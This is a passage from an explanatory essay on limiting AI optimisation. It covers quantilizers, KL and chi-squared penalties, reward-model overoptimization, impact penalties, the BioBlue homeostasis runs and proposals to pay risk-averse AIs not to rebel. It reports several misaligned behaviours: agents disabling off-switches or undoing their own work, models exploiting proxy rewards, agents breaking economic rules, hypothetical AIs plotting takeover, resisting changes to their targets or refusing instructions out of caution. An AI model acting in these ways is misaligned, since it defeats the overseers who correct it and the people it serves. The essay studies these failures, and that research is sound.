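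Best-of-*n* resembles a quantilizer with a *q* of 1/*n* whose trusted distribution is the language model's usual answers. The system can return an answer only if the model writes it at least once in *n* attempts, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance in a single attempt. If *n* is 100, an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being returned, as with a *q* of 1%. Best-of-*n* is slightly milder than the quantilizer, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 answers comes from the top 1%.

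Developers can also train the language model itself to write answers that score highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often a copy of the model from before this training:

training objective = expected score − *β* × KL

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the new model's answers are from the reference model's:

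KL = Σ new(*a*) × log(new(*a*)/reference(*a*))

Here new(*a*) and reference(*a*) are the probabilities that the two models assign to answer *a*. KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A quantilizer has a KL of at most log(1/*q*), and best-of-*n* has a KL of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 nats when *n* is 100.

A KL penalty discourages drift but doesn't provide a quantilizer's guarantee, because KL is an average and doesn't cap how much more likely any single answer can become. If training raises the probability of one disastrous answer from one in a million to one in ten, and scales down all the others by the same factor, the KL is only about 1.06 nats. Best-of-7 has a slightly higher KL, 1.09 nats, but it can make the disastrous answer at most seven times as likely, while the training made it 100,000 times as likely.

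### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when an optimiser pushes a reward model's score too high. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against these proxies, and tracked the large model's score throughout.

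The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing *d* for the square root of KL, they found that

true score under best-of-*n* = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

true score under reinforcement learning = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method. (This *β* is unrelated to the penalty strength.) If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, best-of-*n* reaches its highest true score of 1 at about 150 answers. By 22,000 answers the score has fallen to 0.75, and by 24 million it is back to zero. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

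Larger reward models and more training data generally allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Quality also fell without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing the decline under reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

Later work has clarified how much optimisation is worthwhile. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-*n* can perform optimally with the right *n* if the original model is likely enough to produce good answers, and that it exploits the reward model's errors when *n* is too large.

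Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, related the possible improvement to the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, *K* is the permitted KL, *M* is the number of comparisons between answers, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. Suppose the term for data is 8. Raising *K* from 2 to 8 doubles the maximum gain from 2 to 4 standard deviations, but raising it from 8 to 32 adds nothing and gives the optimiser more opportunity to exploit errors. Ten times as much data would justify raising *K* by at most about 2.3 nats.

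The researchers tested the effect of data using up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers to each question. For the smallest of their three proxies, a formula based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 57.1% for *M*. The square-root formula had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The results support sharply diminishing returns from extra data more strongly than they support this exact formula. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a large reward model stood in for people.

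These findings give developers a selfish reason to limit optimisation, because too much makes the product worse. A platform that wants advertising revenue has less reason to do so, since viewing time is a fairly good proxy for that revenue.

### Which penalty to use

Gao and colleagues found in their experiment that a KL penalty did not change the true score for a given amount of drift, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

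*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for a different penalty. One of its examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic. The designers want shorter journeys and use average speed as a proxy. This is reasonable when people drive normally, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But an optimiser learns to block the slip roads onto the motorway. The cars already on the motorway speed up, which raises the average speed, while drivers on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

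Average speed became a bad proxy because the cars entered situations that rarely arise in normal driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure drift with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (new probability/trusted probability − 1) over what the new system does. Large increases in probability raise χ² much more than they raise KL. In the disastrous-answer example, χ² is about 10,000, compared with 2.8 for best-of-7, although the two have almost the same KL.

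They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under trusted behaviour, and gains are measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true objective must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the true objective might get worse.

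Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in the situations a system reaches, as well as in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted actions, but the patient's blood sugar gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on blood sugar levels detects this drift, which a penalty on each action largely misses.

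The table gives the true score for four tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Trusted behaviour | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Diabetes | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
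| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. The new penalty made the most difference in the diabetes task, where KL on actions did no better than the trusted behaviour. For the chatbot, the improvement is small, and the two columns differ only in the type of divergence, because penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent there. The figures somewhat overstate how well every method would perform in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each, which designers who cannot measure the true objective would have to guess.

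Even a good penalty depends on the reference model, which is usually a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations. If an imitator's training data contains no examples of people dealing with some event, it must give some probability to them responding strangely. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to the pattern "act normally until this event, then maximise reward by any means". An optimiser that adopts this pattern has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however many actions follow. Averaged over a million actions, the divergence per action is tiny, even if no real person would ever behave that way.

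More training data helps very slowly, because new kinds of event keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited simple behaviours that its reference model had not ruled out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but exact versions require too much computation to test.

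### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

A different kind of penalty doesn't require a record of trusted behaviour. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, but it loses points for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

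*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

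The paperclip agent's ordinary plan succeeds with probability 0.95, and seizing a second factory raises this to 0.999. Suppose the agent also has three auxiliary goals, such as making chairs, for which it could earn 10, 8 and 6 points if it did nothing. With the second factory, it could earn 16, 12 and 8. These changes total 12, half the original 24. If *λ* is 0.2, the penalty for the seizure is 0.1, which lowers its score to 0.899. If the ordinary plan changes none of the auxiliary values, it scores 0.95, so the agent chooses it without the engineer having to mention factories in the penalty. But if *λ* is only 0.05, the seizure scores 0.974 and the agent chooses that instead.

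The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps that ability, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing this.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full version of the method, which planned ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings, avoided all these side effects. It also passed two tests for perverse behaviour that a badly designed penalty can cause. In one task, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because the same kinds of damage interfere with many goals.

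Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to other cells as side effects. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of the game. On one task, the agent caused 61% fewer side effects than an agent without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. On a simpler task, it caused 72% fewer side effects and again earned more reward. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. Side effects fell by only about a quarter on one and by 37% on the other, where the agent also earned less reward.

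### How attainable utility preservation fails

The basic method can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for every step it stays on. With rewards discounted by 0.4% a step, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the formula counts the points the agent could still earn by disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a change of 1 point instead of nearly 250. In the grid world, the version that didn't plan ahead disabled the switch for this reason. The complete version avoided the error by comparing the results of several steps of doing nothing.

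The comparison can also create bad incentives. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it may try to prevent ordinary changes. In one grid world, an agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. If the agent instead compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

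Too strong a penalty can stop the agent from doing its task. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the task, and the agent could then no longer achieve the auxiliary goals, so an agent with a *λ* above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough *λ* stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that the original method also requires calculating values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose *λ* and does not guarantee any limit on harm. To address these problems, the paper adapts the method's penalty for language-model agents.

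### Trading algorithms and feeds

Quantilizers and drift penalties keep a system close to a reference, so they slow it down only if the reference is slow. A quantilizer trained on the orders that high-frequency firms place today would start from behaviour already part of the speed race. It would guarantee that expected harm was at most 1/*q* times today's level. It might still prevent a rare disaster, such as an algorithm crashing the market for profit, but the guarantee would weaken over thousands of orders a day.

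A slower reference would be costly for a firm that adopted it alone. In a race, only the first order to arrive counts, so an algorithm that chose at random among good responses would often lose to one that always chose the fastest. The quantilizer also wouldn't stop the firm's engineers from looking for faster chips.

Another reason attainable utility preservation fits trading badly is that money helps with almost any auxiliary goal, so the penalty would fall on profit itself, whether it came from a race or a useful service. The penalty could even discourage a market maker from cancelling a stale offer, because cancelling would prevent a loss that doing nothing would cause. With a high enough *λ*, the algorithm would stop trading.

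A quantilizer looks more promising for a feed, because the chronological feed can serve as a slower reference. The platform could rank the posts in a user's chronological feed by predicted engagement and choose at random from the top half. It would still be optimising engagement, but if 3% of the chronological posts were hostile, hostile posts would make up at most 6% of the ranked feed on average, however much engagement they attracted. An auditor could check this limit by comparing the two feeds.

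The reference would have to stay fixed. Suppose that 5% of the videos in the reference are about body image, and that the company replaces the reference each day with the previous day's feed. With a *q* of 50%, the share of body image videos could rise to 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80% in four days, without breaking the rule on any day. With the original reference, it could never exceed 10%. A chronological feed can also drift, though more slowly, because an engagement ranking influences whom users follow.

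Attainable utility preservation might discourage a feed from making its users dependent on it, since a feed with dependent users could achieve many other goals, such as selling products or spreading political messages. But habits form over weeks or months, so a penalty that compared only the next few videos would miss them, just as the simpler agent in the grid world missed the consequences of disabling its off-switch.

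## Targets with an upper limit: the homeostasis experiments

Quantilizers and impact penalties limit how far an agent departs from trusted behaviour or from doing nothing. Designers can also build a limit into the objective itself. A homeostatic objective rewards keeping a quantity near a target and penalises both too little and too much. An objective with diminishing returns rewards each extra unit less than the one before. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models both kinds of objective. The models often understood them at first, then drifted into extremes.

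### How the two objectives discourage extremes

Homeostasis is a biological term for how a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. Suppose a heating system loses (*t* − 20)² points when the room is at *t* degrees. At 21 degrees it loses 1 point, at 24 it loses 16, and at 28 it loses 64. More heat is useful up to 20 degrees and harmful after that. The system could still gain by making it more certain that the room stays at 20, as the paperclip agent did with its second factory, but it gains nothing by heating the room above 20.

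Squaring the error also encourages balance. If two rooms are each 4 degrees too cold and the system has enough heat to raise one room by 4 degrees, heating only that room leaves a penalty of 16, while raising both by 2 degrees leaves a penalty of 8. If the penalty were the total number of degrees by which the rooms were too cold, it would be 4 under either plan.

Diminishing returns encourage balance between goals that have no natural target, such as saving money and learning skills. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two goals, the first with a weight of 1.1 and the second with a weight of 1. The table compares a plain weighted sum with one in which *x* units spent on a goal are worth log(1 + *x*), using natural logarithms.

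| Units for first goal | Units for second goal | Plain weighted sum | Sum with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11.0 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 10.8 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.2 | 3.41 |
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.40 |

An agent that maximises the plain sum puts everything into the first goal, and would do so even if that goal's weight were 1.001. With logarithms, an even split scores 3.76, while putting everything into the first goal scores 2.64. The best division is about 5.3 units for the first goal and 4.7 for the second, so a small difference in weight has a small effect. If an engineer doubled the first weight to 2.2 by mistake, the agent would still give the second goal 2.75 units.

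However, diminishing returns do not make an agent stop. In the first notification example, each notification added less viewing time than the one before, but the optimiser still sent as many as it could. An agent with 1,000 units and two logarithmic goals would use all 1,000. Only the homeostatic objective has a point beyond which more is worse.

### The four BioBlue environments

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step, the model received the current state, its rewards and a record of earlier steps, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

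| Environment | What happens at each step | What the rewards encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | The model harvests potatoes. The more it leaves, the more grow back, up to a ceiling | Large harvests over the whole run, without big swings from step to step |
| One homeostatic variable | New level = old level + amount consumed + a random change | Staying near the target, with no penalty inside a small range around it |
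| Two homeostatic variables | The same rule applies to each variable separately | Staying near a target of 100 on both, with a penalty of 10 points for each unit above it |
| Two unbounded goals | The model divides up to 10 units between two running totals | Balance, because each unit earns less as that goal's total grows |

In the homeostatic environments, the models could consume any amount except a negative one. If a level rose too high, the model had to wait for random changes to bring it down.

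Both models largely succeeded with one homeostatic variable, keeping it close to the target and responding sensibly to random changes. They therefore seem able to act on the idea of "enough", at least when they have only one variable to control.

The models did less well at sustainability. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini often fell into pointless cycles. In one run it harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation from step 34 to the end. By the last few steps the stock was at its maximum of 20 and grew back to that level even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time. That would have been steadier and a third more than its average of 3.

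### A variable 10,984 above its target

When given two homeostatic variables, both models repeatedly pushed one variable far beyond its target. GPT-4o mini produced the most extreme published run.

| Step | Consumed (first, second) | First variable, relative to target | Second variable, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 12 | 0, 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 26 | 0, 20 | −4 | +284 |
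| 35 | 0, 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6, 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

At step 7 the model correctly consumed nothing, because both variables were already high enough. From step 31 it consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it kept adding 5 with only brief interruptions until it reached 325 at step 99. As a result, the level of the second variable rose faster and faster. At 10 points a unit, the penalty at step 99 was about 110,000, far more than the model gained by consuming.

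The model was still managing the first variable well. That variable was 6 below its target at step 99, and at step 100 the model consumed exactly 6 units to correct it. The second variable, however, was more than 10,000 units too high. Even if the model had stopped consuming, that variable would have taken over 1,500 steps to return to its target, assuming random changes never lowered it by more than 7 units a step, as in the published extracts.

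Other failures were milder. In one GPT-4o mini run, the model did well for 41 steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it consumed almost nothing while the second variable fell from 48 above the target to 31 above, then consumed 5 units at nearly every step and finished 131 above. Claude 3.5 Haiku at one stage answered only with 0 and 7, and one variable drifted 15 units too high.

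The models also went to extremes with the two unbounded goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120, so it was right to shift effort towards the first goal. By step 7 the totals were almost equal, at 149 and 151. But the model kept shifting effort, from 8 units for the first goal to 9 and then to all 10, and stayed there. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the rewards were logarithmic, one more unit for the second goal would by then have been worth seven times as much as one more for the first.

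Pihlakas and Kuriakose also added a sentence to the instructions saying that balancing the totals was beneficial. Performance improved, but in one run GPT-4o mini still moved from an even split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it was putting everything into the second goal, which it did for the remaining 95 steps.

### Why the models might have drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

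- The models may imitate their own recent actions. A language model is trained to continue text, and a record that reads 15, 20, 25 suggests 30.
- They may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better.
- Their training may have combined several goals in a plain weighted sum, which favours putting everything into one.
- A long, repetitive task may gradually change the model's internal state and make its behaviour more erratic.

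The published runs fit the first explanation best. It accounts for the steady steps of 5 and for Claude 3.5 Haiku continuing a shift that was correct only until the totals were equal. A habit of maximising could explain why consumption rose, but not why it rose by the same amount each time or why the model controlled the first variable so well. Weighted sums could explain the neglect of one unbounded goal, but not the run that reached 325, since consuming nothing would have scored better under any sum that included the penalty. The fourth explanation is hard to test without access to the models' internals.

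A later version of *BioBlue* also favours imitation as the explanation, but says it is unclear why the problem arises only with several objectives. A model with one variable also has a record of its own actions that it could imitate. Perhaps it has fewer opportunities to start a pattern, or perhaps its errors are easier to notice when nothing else is reported.

Removing the record would directly test for imitation. The models didn't need the record, because the current levels were enough to work out the best action. If the runaway behaviour then disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, and developers would have a simple remedy. They could also give the job to an ordinary program that consumes the shortfall when a variable is below its target and otherwise consumes nothing.

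These runs make it harder to say where acceleration comes from. Consumption escalated even though the objective was bounded, no rival was competing with the model, and the model was searching so weakly that it missed an obviously better action. An engineer who writes a good objective into an agent's instructions therefore cannot assume that the agent will pursue it for long.

### How far to trust the study

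The study has serious limits. Most of the work took place during a nine-day hackathon in early 2025. Both models date from 2024 and were small even for that year, and ten runs in each environment are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. The researchers labelled failures by hand and published selected examples instead of average scores, because they wanted to describe types of failure rather than rank models. Readers therefore can't tell how typical a run was, even when it clearly failed, as when a variable was 10,984 units above its target.

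The format may also have made the task harder, because the models had to answer with bare numbers and could not write out their reasoning first. A newer model that reasons before it answers might avoid the problem entirely. Pihlakas and Kuriakose are less confident, because developers train such models with more reinforcement learning, and a model that repeats similar reasoning many times might start imitating its earlier reasoning instead.

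A test of more recent models suggests that long tasks still cause trouble, though of a different kind. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces Econ-SafeBench, which gives language-model agents economic goals and rules they must follow. An agent might hold more of an investment than the rules allow in order to raise returns, hide a fee to win more customers, or set wages below the legal minimum to meet a cost target. Every model broke some rules, though the models differed considerably, and agents that complied at first sometimes stopped under sustained pressure.

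This resembles BioBlue's pattern of early success followed by failure, but the likely causes are different. Breaking a position limit can raise an agent's returns, whereas GPT-4o mini's consumption worsened its score. Econ-SafeBench tests whether agents break a rule to pursue an economic goal, and doesn't show whether current models can keep two variables near their targets.

### Training with rewards that level off

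BioBlue described its objectives to models that were already trained. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with concave rewards, which flatten or turn down as a quantity increases. Logarithmic and homeostatic rewards are both concave.

They point out that a well-known method for training chatbots adds together scores for helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights. If these were the two goals in the earlier table, a plain sum would rank an answer that scored 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness above one that scored 5 for each. With logarithms, the balanced answer would rank far higher. The trainer would not have to find exactly the right weights, since the best answer changes only a little when the weights change.

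The proposal is plausible, but BioBlue doesn't test it, because nobody trained a model for the study. The models already had the information that extra units earned less, and in the homeostatic runs they received large penalties for overshooting. If imitation was the cause, a better reward for single answers might do little. Training would probably have to include long tasks with several goals, so that the model learned to abandon a pattern once it stopped working.

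Concave rewards also let an agent trade any goal against the others. An agent with a logarithmic reward for safety will accept slightly less safety in return for enough of something else. Such trades make sense for comfort or cost, but some rules should hold regardless of what the agent could gain by breaking them. Concave rewards also cannot repair a bad proxy, although they give an optimiser less reason to push that proxy to an extreme.

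### Paying an AI that doesn't like to gamble

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies diminishing returns to the resources an AI controls for its own purposes, such as money and computing power. It starts from the possibility that training fails and an AI ends up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. Developers could offer to pay such an AI for cooperating and, subject to some checks, let it spend the money as it likes, so that it would have something to lose by rebelling.

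The price depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose it thinks that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, even an offer it fully trusts would have to exceed half the universe. Forethought proposes training it to value wealth of *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

By this formula, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and nothing is worth more than 1. A 50% chance of taking over the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. If it values future payments 10% less for each year it has to wait, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough.

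The upper limit matters as much as the diminishing returns. An AI that values *w* dollars at log(1 + *w*) also gains less from each extra dollar, but the value it can gain has no upper limit. If taking over were worth 10<sup>20</sup> dollars, that AI would want about 40% of the prize under the same odds. A logarithm therefore works well for balancing ordinary goals but does little to deter an agent from a gamble with an enormous prize.

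Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the formula above, it cooperates, but if the formula's 0.01 were 1, it would value $10 almost as highly as $394 and would steal. If the number were 0.000001, deterring a rebellion would cost about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable AI. Developers therefore have a wide margin for error in choosing the number.

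An AI with this design still wants more resources, even when the extra is worth almost nothing to it. Forethought accepts that an AI without this desire might be better, but expects training to produce it anyway because resources help with so many tasks. It therefore proposes shaping the desire. A risk-averse AI would refuse a dangerous gamble but still take a safe opportunity to expand.

It could also do useful work on risky projects. Hedge funds often employ traders who dislike risking their own money, and design bonuses that encourage them to take sensible risks with the fund's money. Developers could pay an AI in a similar way.

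### Do small lessons carry over to large stakes?

Developers can offer an AI real gambles worth a few dollars, but they cannot let it practise refusing real gambles with enormous stakes. The proposal works only if caution learned with small sums carries over to those stakes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between cooperating and rebelling for astronomically large prizes.

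| Method | How often the model chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| The two most effective training methods | About 70% |

The researchers found similar effects in four other small models. The improvement is large, given that the prizes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. But the best versions still chose to rebel about 30% of the time. At that rate, a model facing five independent choices would cooperate in all of them only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

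Recognising suitably risk-averse reasoning was much easier. A separate reward model preferred it to the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. So developers can probably reward the behaviour accurately, and the harder problem is getting the model to keep behaving that way when the stakes rise. The tests were written questions about imaginary prizes, and an AI with a hidden goal might answer them cautiously but act differently when it had a real opportunity.

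### Waiting for a safer chance to rebel

The payments work only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argues that a cautious AI might wait until a takeover was nearly certain to succeed. A bolder AI might rebel early and fail, which would persuade people that the danger was real. By this argument, developers might even prefer their AIs to take risks.

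Thornley replies that an AI would attempt an early takeover only if it had some chance of succeeding, perhaps more than 1%, which is a large risk to take for a warning. Developers could instead pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goal. For example, they could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promise no consequences for disobeying. If it spent the money on something else, they would learn that its goals differed from theirs. A reply on Forethought's newsletter also argues that such a confession could serve as a warning without the damage. The critic still expects people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than a deal made in a laboratory, and that seems likely.

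Another objection concerns work that people cannot easily judge, such as AI safety research. Alex Mallen argues that payment buys work only as good as the buyer can measure. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the result. In the earlier example, a payment five years from now would have to be about $633 instead of $394. This seems reasonable if the AI believes its developers will still exist and keep their word, but five years is a long time in a fast-changing industry.

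Risk aversion could also make an AI too cautious to follow instructions. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare and is told to do something that would almost certainly help people but slightly increase the chance of a terrible future. It might refuse, or do something drastic to prevent that future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers an AI that follows instructions within firm rules.

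Outsiders might also try to bribe the AI, but its caution makes this harder. If it thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, the outsider cannot win by offering more, even the whole universe. But an outsider with a better reputation than the developers could hire it very cheaply.

### Who sets the targets, and how they could change

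Someone has to choose how much is enough. In BioBlue, the researchers chose a target of 100. For risk aversion, Forethought suggests that AI companies write the behaviour they want into their model specs, the documents that describe how their systems should act. That would leave the decision with the companies unless lawmakers or customers insisted on taking part.

A company's choice of target can undo the benefit of having one. If a video platform gave its feed a homeostatic target of 60 minutes a day, this would reward the feed for discouraging two-hour sessions, but also for lengthening the visits of someone content with 20 minutes. Penalising only time above the target would remove the incentive to lengthen short visits, but a company that sells advertising might still set the target at three hours.

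A badly chosen target can also make an agent neglect well-chosen ones. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, and one variable is 1 unit from a sensible target while another is 20 units from an impossible one. Moving the first variable one unit closer reduces the penalty by 1, while moving the second one unit closer reduces it by 39 (400 − 361). The agent will therefore concentrate on the impossible target. Someone could exploit this to manipulate the agent by pushing one variable far out of range.

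Targets will need to change as circumstances do, and an agent might resist. If it expects people to lower its target from 100 to 50 and judges the future by the old target, it expects to lose 2,500 points at every step after the change. It would lose only 1 point a step if the target were lowered by 1, so it should resist gradual changes less, unless it foresees the eventual target.

Engineers could instead score the agent by its distance from the current target, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The agent would then lose nothing in the long run when someone changed the target. But if it could change the target itself, it could get a perfect score by setting it to the room's current temperature, however hot that was, so people would have to keep the setting out of its control.

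Developers can't adjust an AI's risk aversion directly, because it comes from training. Forethought thinks an AI with these preferences would have little reason to abandon them on reflection, which helps if the preferences are right but makes a mistake harder to correct. Developers could more easily change the payment. Because the necessary sums are so small, Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case the AI turns out to be less cautious or less trusting than its developers intended.

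## Competition and economic growth as sources of acceleration

An AI company that gives its agent a modest target still has to compete with companies that don't, just as an app that limits its notifications loses viewing time to a rival. Some researchers therefore expect redesigns of individual systems to fail as long as the economy around them rewards expansion. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa goes furthest, arguing that modern societies have to keep growing and speeding up just to stay as they are.

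### Does a modern economy have to grow?

In *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017) define a society as modern if it needs economic growth, better technology and constant innovation to preserve its existing institutions and distribution of wealth. They call this "dynamic stabilization" and compare capitalist economies to a bicycle, which is steadier at speed and tips over when it stops. Without growth, companies close and people lose their jobs. Tax revenue then falls while public spending rises, and the government may lose its legitimacy. They cite the crisis in Greece as an example.

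A steady growth rate also means escalation. An economy of 100 units growing 3% a year adds 3 units in the first year and about 6.1 in the 25th. Rosa and his co-authors attribute the pressure to three processes. Appropriation brings new areas of life into the market, acceleration speeds up technology and daily life, and activation is the state's effort to make people more productive. A fitness tracker that affects its wearer's insurance premium involves all three.

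Growth rates alone can't test this theory, because needing growth is different from achieving it. A recession doesn't refute the theory, and the resulting hardship supports it. Steady growth doesn't confirm it either, since people may want more without needing it. The best counter-evidence would be a capitalist country that stopped growing for decades but kept unemployment low and its public finances sound. Even then, Rosa's supporters could reply that the country was no longer modern, because Rosa's definition of modernity includes needing growth.

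The claim about daily life is easier to check. In *The Crisis of Dynamic Stabilization and the Sociology of Resonance*, a 2017 interview in Public Seminar, Rosa says that the world changes at ever shorter intervals and that people respond by trying to live faster. Brad Aeon analysed how about 237,000 Americans spent their time between 2003 and 2019 and found a slight slowdown. People switched between places less and slept more, and the share who always felt rushed fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016. Trends in other countries varied. These results are evidence against a general speeding-up of daily life, but an economy could still depend on growth while people's days became calmer.

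Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation?*, reviewed five kinds of explanation for what might force an economy to grow. They rejected several popular ones, including the idea that interest on debt requires growth. Suppose a baker pays a lender £5 in interest each year, and the lender spends it on the baker's bread. The baker can use the same £5 to pay the next year's interest, so the bakery doesn't need to grow. The debt causes trouble only if the lender keeps saving the money. Profit doesn't require growth either, because the baker can spend all of it each year and keep the bakery the same size.

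Richters and Siemoneit find that new technology and competition together create pressure to grow. When a rival buys a machine that cuts its costs, a firm has to invest as well or lose customers. The machines also allow fewer workers to produce the same amount. If productivity rises by 2% a year and output stays the same, an economy that needs 100 workers today will need about 82 in ten years, and governments promote growth to keep the other 18 employed. Alternatively, cutting the working week from 40 hours to about 33 would keep all 100 in work without growth, if people accepted more free time instead of more income.

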